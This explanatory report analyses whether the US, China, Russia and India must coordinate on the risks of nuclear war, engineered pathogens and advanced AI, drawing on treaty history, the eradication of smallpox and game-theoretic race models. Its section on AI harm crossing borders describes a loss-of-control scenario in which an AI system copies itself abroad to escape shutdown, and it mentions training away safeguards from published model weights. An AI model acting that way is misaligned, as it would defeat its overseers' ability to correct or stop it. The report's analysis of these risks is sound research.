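# Great-power coordination on existential and global catastrophic risks: when it is needed and what makes it hard

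## The risks, the four powers and the argument for coordination

Great-power coordination on catastrophic risk means that the most powerful states restrain themselves or work together so that none of them causes a disaster that harms everyone. This report covers the risks of nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and coordination among four powers, the United States, China, Russia and India.

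An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This is essentially the definition in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry. A catastrophe whose survivors could never rebuild a society would also count. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, though authors set different thresholds. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 3 to 6% of humanity, would not meet that threshold.

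Many writers on existential risk regard extinction as far worse than the largest catastrophe that humanity survives. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction also prevents all the history that would have followed. The case for coordination does not depend on this ranking, since a government that rejects it still has ample reason to prevent a war that kills 99% of people. The ranking matters mainly for how much effort a very small probability of extinction deserves.

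### Three dangers

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces*, the annual estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Blast, fire and radiation from an all-out war between Russia and the United States would probably not kill the whole population of either country. The larger threat to everyone else is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. The Global Priorities Project cites one model in which 4,000 weapons cool the planet by about 8°C and make it impossible to grow food for four to five years. It also cites models in which a regional war with 100 weapons puts two billion people at risk of starvation, but it says this may be too pessimistic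 and stresses that the climate effects are very uncertain. This uncertainty matters because most of the harm to countries outside the war would come from the smoke.

Natural disease is unlikely to exterminate humanity. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly stops spreading, and biologists attribute fewer than 4% of the 833 plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500 to infection. Engineering could remove this trade-off between lethality and spread. To threaten humanity's long-term future, a pathogen would probably need to be extremely lethal (or sterilising) and extremely infectious, with symptoms that appear too late for anyone to respond. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project judged that making such a pathogen was close to impossible, but expected falling costs to bring it within reach of states and perhaps of terrorist groups. That judgement is now nine years old, and the field moves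 fast. Pathogens can also be released by accident. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian et al., 2026) cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, most of which resulted from procedural errors by staff. Nearly all such accidents stay small, and although they show that containment fails, they are little evidence of how close anyone is to engineering a plague.

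Advanced AI is the least familiar of the three risks. The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. The Global Priorities Project describes two ways it could lead to disaster. First, it could upset the balance between states or help people build other dangerous technologies, adding to the nuclear and biological risks. Second, it could be so powerful and opaque that its makers could not ensure that it behaves as they intend. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so the case for this risk rests on argument and on the behaviour of weaker systems. AI is already used in nuclear command and control, though Kristensen and Korda report that it is currently assumed to do mainly support work, such as predicting maintenance and training staff.

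These dangers are also controlled by different actors. Governments own the warheads. Public health institutes, universities and private laboratories hold dangerous pathogens, and private companies build most of the leading AI systems. A government can keep a promise to limit its missiles by giving orders to its own forces, but to keep a promise about laboratories or AI companies, it must first be able to control those in its own country.

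### Where the claim comes from

The idea that rivals must jointly control a technology they all fear goes back to the atomic bomb. In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck warned the US government that it could not keep a monopoly on the weapon and that safety would require an international agreement. Scientists from the project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December. In 1946 the United States proposed a version of the idea, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but it failed. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

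Research on existential risk widened the list of dangers. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped nuclear war, engineered diseases and badly designed superintelligence together as existential risks. The Global Priorities Project later made three proposals for diplomacy on such risks, which concerned research on cooling the climate artificially, exercises for severe pandemics, and more attention to existential risk. It addressed them to the international community as a whole and did not propose a bargain between particular rivals.

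*Great Power Coordination* (McMahon-Cole, 2022) states that countries cannot address these risks in isolation and that the response must come from several of them, "especially China, the US, India and Russia". It is a short profile written for Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students choose research topics. The profile is a call for research, and it asserts the need for coordination without arguing for it at length.

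### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The harm crosses borders. A catastrophe that starts in one country reaches the others, and often comes back to the country that started it. How much comes back helps decide whether rivals gain more by racing or by restraint.
2. Several states can each cause the harm. If only one could, its own good conduct would be enough. The test is a count of the states whose participation an agreement would need, and the answer may differ for each danger.
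3. No state can control the others. This fails if one state could remove the danger alone, whether by its own technology, by payment or by force.
4. Therefore prevention needs joint restraint, in which each state holds back from something, or joint effort, in which each contributes something. Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is in trouble if deterrence, defences or some other substitute can do the work of an agreement.

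The harm from an asteroid on course for Earth would be global, but no state causes it, and a single country with a good enough space programme might deflect the asteroid. Other countries could free ride, taking the benefit without contributing, and be just as safe. The Global Priorities Project likewise says that one powerful actor may be able to divert an asteroid, whereas preventing nuclear war requires most or all of the world's nations to cooperate. Both kinds of protection are global public goods, since they benefit every country whether or not it contributed. But with nuclear war, a state can spend heavily on its own safety and still depend on what its rival does.

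The argument has two limits. It concerns only preventing the whole danger, and a state acting alone can often reduce a risk that it cannot remove, for example by making its own laboratories safer. It also does not show that coordination is possible, since rivals may badly need an agreement and still be unable to reach one.

### Agreements without a world government

No authority above states can impose a solution. Under international law, an agreement binds a state only if the state consents to join. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them, as can Britain and France. In a survey first published in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. They also found that existing institutions often lack clear means of enforcement.

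Nearly every state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which regulates chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though the treaty has no central enforcement body. The Global Priorities Project cites it as evidence that states sometimes resist the temptation to free ride, but acknowledges that many existential risks may be much harder to resolve.

States can coordinate through treaties, political commitments and informal channels. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home, though it may let them withdraw. A political commitment is a public pledge without legal force, which a government can drop if it accepts the damage to its reputation. An informal channel, such as a meeting between scientists or former officials, commits nobody to anything but lets each side learn what the other fears and might accept.

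New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When it expired in February 2026, Russian officials said that Russia would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Unlike the treaty, this pledge was not legally binding. The official declarations about deployed forces made under the treaty also ended. Kristensen and Korda note that outside analysts had relied on them too.

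Those declarations were part of verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Verification can include data exchanges, on-site inspections and satellite observation. It matters most between rivals, because a state that restrains itself while the other side secretly cheats may end up worse off than if it had never agreed. How well verification works depends heavily on how easily the relevant facilities can be found and identified. Missile silos are large and fixed, but a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines from the outside.

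### Why these four

McMahon-Cole puts the United States and China first because of their economic, technological and military power. The profile also cites power transition theory, the idea that conflict becomes more likely as a rising state catches up with an established one. Neither reason explains why all four countries are on the list. Looking at how much of each danger the four countries account for is a more direct way to judge it.

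The estimates are good for warheads but poor for laboratories. The usual measure for laboratories is the number of facilities at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment, because having more of them raises the risk of an accident with the worst pathogens, as RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) points out. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found 51 in operation and another 18 planned or under construction. It also scored each host country on its rules for safety, security and the oversight of risky research. Frontier AI has no unit comparable to the warhead, so the last column of the table compares the most capable models that each country's companies build.

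| | Nuclear warheads, January 2026 | Highest-containment laboratories, early 2023 | Laboratory rules, score out of 48 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,042 (3,700 usable) | 28, counting BSL-4 and BSL-3+ together | 42 | Strongest models |
| Russia | 5,420 (4,400 usable) | At least 1 BSL-4 | 27 | No developer at the frontier |
| China | 620 | At least 2 BSL-4 | 33 | Some months behind the United States |
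| India | 190 | 2 BSL-4, with 4 more planned | 11 | No developer at the frontier |

BSL-3+ laboratories operate one level below BSL-4, with extra precautions. The figures for China and Russia are minimums, and all the laboratory counts are uncertain because no international registry exists. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a more recent count of 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, but also a World Health Organization figure of only 43. Estimates for BSL-3 laboratories vary as widely. The same review cites 3,515 in 149 countries, while a 2022 search of published papers found them in only 57 countries, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*. That article attributes the prominence of the United States partly to rules that require its researchers to publish, so a high count may reflect openness as well as activity.

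The scores measure only a country's laws, which its laboratories may ignore. But one part of them covers the oversight of dual-use research, meaning peaceful work that others could misuse, and this bears directly on engineered pathogens. For this part, King's College London gave the United States five points out of 10, India one, and China and Russia none.

The United States and Russia clearly belong on the list for nuclear weapons because together they hold about 83% of usable warheads. China's arsenal is much smaller but is growing faster than any other. Even if China had 1,000 warheads in 2030, its arsenal would be only about a quarter the size of either the American or the Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). For AI, the list includes only the United States and China. Russia belongs on the overall list because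 of its warheads and, less certainly, its part in biological risk.

India's place among the four powers is the most open to dispute, and McMahon-Cole offers no argument for it. India has no permanent seat on the Security Council and no company at the AI frontier, and its nuclear arsenal is smaller than that of France or Britain. But it is the world's most populous country and has nuclear-armed rivals on two borders. In May 2025 it attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although SIPRI records that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. It also plans to triple its number of BSL-4 laboratories and has little regulation in place. The case for including India is therefore strong in talks on nuclear war in Asia and fair in talks on pathogens. In talks on AI, the case so far rests mostly on the influence India may have in the future.

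Other countries would also have a claim to be included if the test were present capability. France has about 370 warheads, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase and ended publication of the total. Britain has about 225 and has raised its ceiling to 260. Pakistan has about 170, and any agreement meant to prevent a war in South Asia would need it as much as India. Europe has 45 of the 106 BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories that King's College London found in operation, more than any other region. Canada was the only country to score high on oversight of dual-use research.

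## Testing whether one state could remove the danger alone

Whether one state could remove a danger alone depends on whether the harm reaches countries that did not cause it and on who controls its sources. A government can make its people safe just by behaving well unless the harm spreads across borders and several states control its sources.

### Kinds of public good

Economists distinguish several kinds of public good by how countries' contributions combine.

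- Best shot: the largest single contribution decides how much everyone gets, so one country's success is enough.
- Sum of efforts: all contributions add up. Slowing climate change works like this, and Monaco can stay out of it without much effect.
- Weakest link: the smallest contribution decides the outcome. The world can eradicate polio only if every country stops its transmission.
- Mutual restraint: states produce the good by not doing something, such as using a weapon.

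The economist Scott Barrett organised his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) around these differences. He places the first three kinds on a spectrum from goods one country can supply to goods that need every country, as Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book. Barrett gives mutual restraint its own chapter, and it differs from the other kinds because no state can make up for another's lack of restraint. A rich country can cut its emissions further when a neighbour cuts too little, or pay for a poor country's vaccines, but it cannot cancel another state's missile launch by firing fewer missiles itself.

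Weakest-link goods discourage free riding, although they sound like the hardest to supply. A player who shirks lowers the level of the good for everyone, including himself. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. All the players in its experiments were able to contribute, which is not true of every state.

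Deflecting an asteroid is the standard example of a best-shot good. The impact of an asteroid more than 1 km wide could cool the whole planet. In September 2022 NASA, the American space agency, crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. NASA needed no treaty for this. States still share much of the work of finding asteroids and planning missions. Rhodes and Kemp rate these arrangements as good, but worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew.

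Rivalry could still cause trouble in dealing with an asteroid. If there were little warning, a nuclear explosive might be the only effective tool, but treaties forbid nuclear explosions in space. According to a University of Reading blog post, Russia has indicated that it would probably launch first and argue about the law afterwards. The post also warns that nuclear powers could use asteroids as a pretext for developing new warheads.

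### How far the harm from nuclear war would travel

Governments control the sources of a nuclear war, so the uncertain part of the test is how far the harm would spread. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that if smoke rose into the stratosphere, it could spread around the globe for years because no rain falls there to wash it out. The resulting nuclear winter would reach other countries and damage harvests in both hemispheres. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand, which is about as far from any likely target as a country can be, might feed itself in such a case.

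The best-known estimate of the famine comes from Lili Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 ran six war scenarios through models of climate, crops and fisheries. *Extinction of the human species* reports their main results as more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. The figures count people who would have no food at the end of the second year if international trade stopped.

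In the smallest scenario, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, sending 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and leaving about 255 million people without food. In the largest war between them, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each produce 47 million tonnes of soot and leave 2.5 billion people without food. In the war between Russia and the United States, 4,400 such weapons produce 150 million tonnes. Its explosions and fires would kill about 360 million people directly, so the great majority of the 5 billion would die of hunger, most of them in countries that took no part in the war.

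The larger scenarios assume more weapons than either war would probably involve. India and Pakistan now have about 360 warheads between them, fewer than the 500 assumed. A scenario with 250 weapons also exceeds 2 billion deaths, but only if every weapon has a yield of 100 kilotons. The estimates also depend on how well people would adapt, for example by changing crops or restoring trade.

The more basic dispute is over how much soot a regional war would send high into the atmosphere. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, predicted much less soot, and therefore much less harm to the climate. Their critics replied that the target they had simulated, a suburb of Atlanta, contained far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe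 cooling, while scientists at laboratories that design American weapons have generally doubted it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal has shaped their judgement. That may be so, but it does not settle how high smoke rises, and Ross accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee traced the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found that each step adds uncertainty. Researchers have a poor understanding of how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns and how quickly rain removes the soot. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The largest is less than half the size of Xia's, and the committee noted that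 states would more plausibly use about half of their arsenals than all of them. It did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. According to Ross, the committee found broad agreement that a large amount of soot at high altitude would cool the whole planet, but disagreement about whether that much soot would reach that altitude. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same subject in 2027.

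Besides causing hunger, soot in the stratosphere could harm people across borders by destroying ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. The effects would last for a century, because exposure raises a person's risk for life. But the calculation assumes the same 5 million tonnes of soot, so it is not separate evidence that the soot would rise.

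There is a fairly strong case that a war between Russia and the United States would cause global harm, since even a fraction of the modelled soot could ruin harvests in countries that import food. It is much less clear that a regional war would. If the weapons laboratories are right, a war in South Asia would be a disaster mainly for South Asia. Nine governments control nuclear weapons, and one that disarmed would remain exposed to a war between the others.

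### Pathogens and the least careful source

A contagious pathogen can spread worldwide from a single place. In 2004 leaders in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, stopped taking part in polio vaccination because they believed the vaccine was contaminated. Polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run special vaccination campaigns in areas with more than 300 million people. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, uses the episode to show how one local administration can endanger an effort that had already cost more than $3 billion.

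An engineered pathogen could spread from the least careful laboratory or group, and strict rules elsewhere would not prevent its release. Other countries might not notice in time. In Sudan, one type of poliovirus circulated undetected for more than three years and another for nearly five, although official measures of surveillance had looked satisfactory. Nobody can permanently close off the sources of dangerous viruses, because scientists can build some of them from published genomes. A country can partly protect itself with vaccines and border controls, but it cannot prevent an outbreak by making only its own laboratories safe.

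### Smallpox across the Cold War divide

Smallpox shows that rivals can supply a weakest-link good. The Soviet Union had stopped transmission at home by 1936, but travellers from neighbouring countries still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Other countries had the same problem, which *Rethinking malaria* calls "ping-pong smallpox". In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed worldwide eradication at the World Health Organization (WHO) assembly in Minneapolis. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* recounts that he led the first Soviet delegation to attend in the organisation's ten years. Zhdanov argued that a joint campaign would cost less than vaccinating every country's people indefinitely, and offered 25 million doses to start it.

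The assembly agreed but provided little money. In the early 1960s the WHO spent about $0.5 million a year on smallpox, although vaccinating everyone at risk would have cost an estimated $98 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. The United States preferred its own failing campaign against malaria. It changed its position in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson wanted to improve an image damaged by the Vietnam War, and the WHO began an intensified programme in 1967. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) argues that progress before 1967 made this later phase possible, although many accounts treat 1967 as the real beginning. Miller and colleagues' figures partly support the paper's argument, since about 30 countries stopped transmission in the earlier period.

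The two superpowers contributed different resources to smallpox eradication. The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, while the United States spent $32 million and sent more than 100 technical staff, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a CSIS case study. The National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease* estimates that the Soviet Union supplied more than 80% of the vaccine needed. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the programme. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* repeats his later claim that the head of the WHO had wanted an American in charge so that the United States would take the blame when the programme failed. But Isao Arita, who succeeded Henderson, remembered the WHO head defending eradication. The superpowers mostly left the experts alone. When some Soviet doses didn't work, Henderson settled the matter quietly with his Soviet counterparts.

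The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The intensified programme had cost about $298 million, of which international donors paid $98 million and the countries that still had the disease paid $200 million. (CSIS counts only $64 million in donor contributions.) Miller and colleagues estimate the benefits at $1.42 billion a year. India gained $722 million of this, mainly because its people no longer caught the disease. The United States gained $150 million, mainly because it could stop vaccinating.

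Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that the benefits of eradicating smallpox exceeded the costs by more than 400 to one, yet concludes that eradication "very nearly failed". Part of his explanation, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, is that rich countries each hoped that others would pay.

Miller and colleagues also work out when a weakest-link good needs an agreement. A country that gains enough from eliminating a disease at home will do it whatever others do. If elimination is worthwhile only once the others have succeeded, the country needs assurance that they will. The hardest case is when the last country with the disease would gain too little to finish the job, so others have to pay it or put pressure on it. China, which was outside the WHO, stopped transmission without international help. India also had good reason to eliminate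 the disease, but its first attempt failed because it lacked organisation and an effective strategy. Most of the campaign's weak links had the same problems as India, and outside money, vaccine and staff could strengthen them.

Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It had no animal host, it spread slowly, every patient had a visible rash, and one dose of vaccine lasted for years. More importantly, no government gained an advantage over a rival by letting the disease circulate, whereas a government that secretly keeps a weapon might. The Soviet Union was preparing smallpox for use as a weapon while it donated vaccine to the world, and the United States and Russia still hold the last known stocks of the live virus, whose destruction remains in dispute, as Slair notes.

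### How harm from AI could cross borders

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy them, run the model and train away its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. Someone in one country could then use a model built in another to attack hospitals or power grids in a third, or to get help making a pathogen. Theft of unpublished weights would have the same result. Even strict rules on misuse in the developer's country would not bind a user abroad.

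Loss of control would happen if an AI system pursued goals its makers did not intend and they could not stop it. Such a system would act through computer networks, most of which cross borders. If it copied itself to machines abroad, its makers could no longer shut it down by cutting the power to one data centre. This argument assumes that the system could obtain computers, and probably money or human help, without anyone stopping it. Large models need specialised chips, which limits where a copy could run. The argument is firmer for misuse, because it requires no assumptions about a model's goals, only that the model could do serious damage.

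American and Chinese companies build the strongest models, so neither government could remove the danger by stopping its own developers. How many other states would need to act depends on how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 survey that found 45 projects in 30 countries aiming at human-level AI or beyond, of which only 15 did any safety research. But the survey counted projects by what they aimed to build, and far fewer organisations can afford to train a frontier model. If only frontier models are dangerous, an agreement might need only a few states. If models well behind the frontier are dangerous too, the number of states needed grows every year as computing gets cheaper.

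### Four actors with a 2% chance each

*Cooperate or perish*, a short essay by Ben Harack for Vision of Earth, says that both AI and biotechnology may create weakest-link risks. Simple arithmetic shows that this is only partly right. Suppose that four actors each have an independent 2% chance of causing a global disaster in the next decade. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that all four avoid disaster is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 7.8%.

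If one actor gives up the dangerous activity completely, the total risk from the other three is 5.9%, about a quarter lower than before. Over a century at the same rates, this would lower the chance of disaster from 55% to 45%. The problem is much closer to a sum of efforts than to a weakest link, since each actor's reduction lowers the risk but cannot eliminate it alone.

A true weak link appears when some actors are less careful than others. Suppose that three careful actors each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 10% chance, for a total of 12.7%. Eliminating the risk from all three careful actors would lower the total to 10%, while making the careless one as careful as the others would lower it to 3.9%. A country can therefore reduce its risk more by improving the world's least careful laboratory than by perfecting its own.

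Real actors are rarely independent. If all four rely on the same flawed safety method, they may fail together. In the extreme case, either all of them fail or none does. The total risk is then only 2%, but one actor's withdrawal doesn't reduce it. Actors also respond to each other. If one stops and the other three relax enough to halve their own risks to 1% each, the total drops to 3%. If they hurry to take its place and their risks rise to 3% each, the total becomes 8.7%, which is worse than before anyone stopped. The gain from one actor's restraint disappears once the others' risks reach about 2.7% each. The independent model fits nuclear war especially badly, because Russia and the United States would fight the same war, and the chance that either starts it depends on what it fears from the other.

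### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The risk grows with the number of actors. If a thousand independent actors each had only a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster would be 63%. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would follow if technology put mass destruction within reach of that many people. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if people could have made them from sand in a kitchen, which nobody could rule out in advance.

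Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a similarly severe economic collapse. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its collective-action problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a means of mass destruction if they had it.

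Bostrom describes several ways a world could be vulnerable, each calling for a different remedy. If individuals can cause the disaster, states need extremely effective policing, which might mean constant surveillance of everyone. If a new weapon gives powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, the remedy is effective global governance, and an agreement between great powers might provide part of it. Bostrom does not claim to have proved the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he weighs the benefits of surveillance against its dangers.

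Critics doubt both the hypothesis and the proposed remedy. Nobody knows how many black balls the urn contains, but humanity has not yet drawn one, which is at least weak evidence that they are rare. A vaccine platform or a better detector can also make an earlier discovery less dangerous, so the order of discovery matters as well as the contents of the urn. Bostrom accepts this and favours developing protective technologies first, but the point weakens the suggestion that only a radical change in government could save a vulnerable world. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), added that civilisation could become vulnerable through growing complexity, without any single fatal invention.

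The objection to the cure is more serious. Economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat* had already argued that a world government could become a dictatorship with no outside rivals to bring it down, which would itself be an existential risk. A surveillance system built to catch every would-be mass murderer would give such a government the tools it needed. Bostrom's argument gives some support to coordination between the four powers, but if he is right about individuals, a pact between them would be far from sufficient. Each would have to police everyone on its territory, and so would nearly 190 other states.

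## Working out whether rivals gain by racing or by restraint

Rivals are more likely to restrain themselves if each of them gains by it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to check whether they would. Its results are only as reliable as the values and probabilities used, and for advanced AI nobody knows these well.

### The prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and chicken

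A payoff table lists what each side gets from every combination of choices. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two countries, A and B, deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1. If only one country has them, it can take 2 from the other. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

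| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B doesn't build, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. Building is better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get −1, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Cold War build-up fits the pattern fairly well, since the United States and the Soviet Union each made tens of thousands of warheads at great expense and neither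 gained a lasting advantage.

An outcome is stable if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In the table above, the only stable outcome is for both countries to build.

An assurance game has two stable outcomes, because each side prefers restraint only if it trusts the other to show restraint too. The forum post treats the use of nuclear weapons in this way. If nobody strikes, both countries get 0. A country that strikes a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and gets −2, so peace is stable. If its rival strikes, a country gets −5 by holding back and −4 by striking too, because striking destroys some of the weapons aimed at it. War is therefore also stable, and a country that becomes convinced an attack is coming has a reason to attack. The two superpowers addressed this problem in a 1990 joint statement, which *The Manhattan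 Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the only formal agreement on strategic stability so far. The statement aimed to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by favouring weapons that could survive one, since a frightened country has less reason to strike first if doing so would destroy less.

In the game of chicken, named after a contest between two drivers speeding towards each other, each side most wants the other to back down, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The stable outcomes are those in which exactly one side gives way, so each tries to look as if it cannot. The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and the Soviet Union removed them in return for concessions that included a secret American promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey. In *Superintelligence and the Triple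 Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think a state might run such a risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI.

Nuclear weapons appear in all three examples, so the technology alone does not determine which game the rivals are playing. The political scientist Robert Jervis had recognised this by 1978. As Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safe make others less safe, as both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

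### A race with a 15% chance of disaster

Suppose two rivals can each race to build superintelligence or pause. The prize is worth 1, and they share it equally if both pause. Each racer independently has a 15% chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses C. If there is no disaster, a lone racer wins the prize and the other side gets 0, while if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

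When both race, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.85², or 72.25%, so the chance of disaster is 27.75%. Each side has a 36.1% chance of winning safely. The table shows one side's average payoff for each combination of choices, first as a formula and then for three values of C.

| | Average payoff | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
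| It races alone | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.361 − 0.2775C | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |
| It pauses alone | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |

If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, that is, when C is below about 2.33. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.361 − 0.2775C is more than −0.15C, that is, when C is below about 2.83. These two thresholds give three cases.

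- If C is below 2.33, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If C is between 2.33 and 2.83, each side does best by copying the other, so trust decides. At C = 2.5, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause.
- If C is above 2.83, pausing is better whatever the rival does, and neither side needs to trust the other.

This scale sets losing the race safely at zero. A C of 2.5 means that the gap between losing safely and disaster is two and a half times the gap between losing safely and winning. A government that sees defeat as almost as bad as annihilation therefore has a low C, even if it takes the danger seriously.

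Racing can also be the rational choice for each side even when it leaves both badly off. Once C exceeds 1.30, two racers can each expect to end up worse off than if they had lost a safe race. But each still does better by racing until C reaches 2.33, because a side that paused would still be exposed to a disaster caused by the other and would have no chance of winning the prize. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar for companies. In their model, firms in a large enough market race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

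### Cutting corners to win

The example fixes each racer's risk at 15%, but competition may make racers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) built the original formal model of an AI race around this idea. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of one. The teams also have a level of enmity, which measures how much each would mind another's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

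In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team cuts safety until the added danger outweighs the better chance of winning. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the maximum, and abilities that vary at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. It rises to 67% if everyone knows everyone's ability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero in the first case and 42% in the second. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects. But their model assumes that disaster is never worse than a fully hostile rival's success, so its teams have less reason to be careful than a state that fears extinction more than defeat.

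If competition erodes safety, the worked example can become a game of chicken. Suppose a lone racer still has a 15% risk, but two racers push each other to 30% each. A state now gains by racing against another racer only if C is below about 0.68, but it still gains by racing against a state that pauses if C is below 2.33. Between those values, each side wants to race if the other pauses, but would rather pause if the other is sure to race. The advantage goes to the side that convinces the other it will never stop. Public vows to win no matter what then make sense as a tactic, but the danger is that both sides will make them.

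The incentive to race also depends on how much each side values a joint pause. Suppose that value were 0.25 instead of 0.5, with the original 15% risks. As long as C was below 4, a state would then do better by racing than by pausing if its rival paused. With C between 2.83 and 4, the game would again be chicken. An agreement that preserves the benefits of AI for both sides is therefore easier to keep than a bare prohibition.

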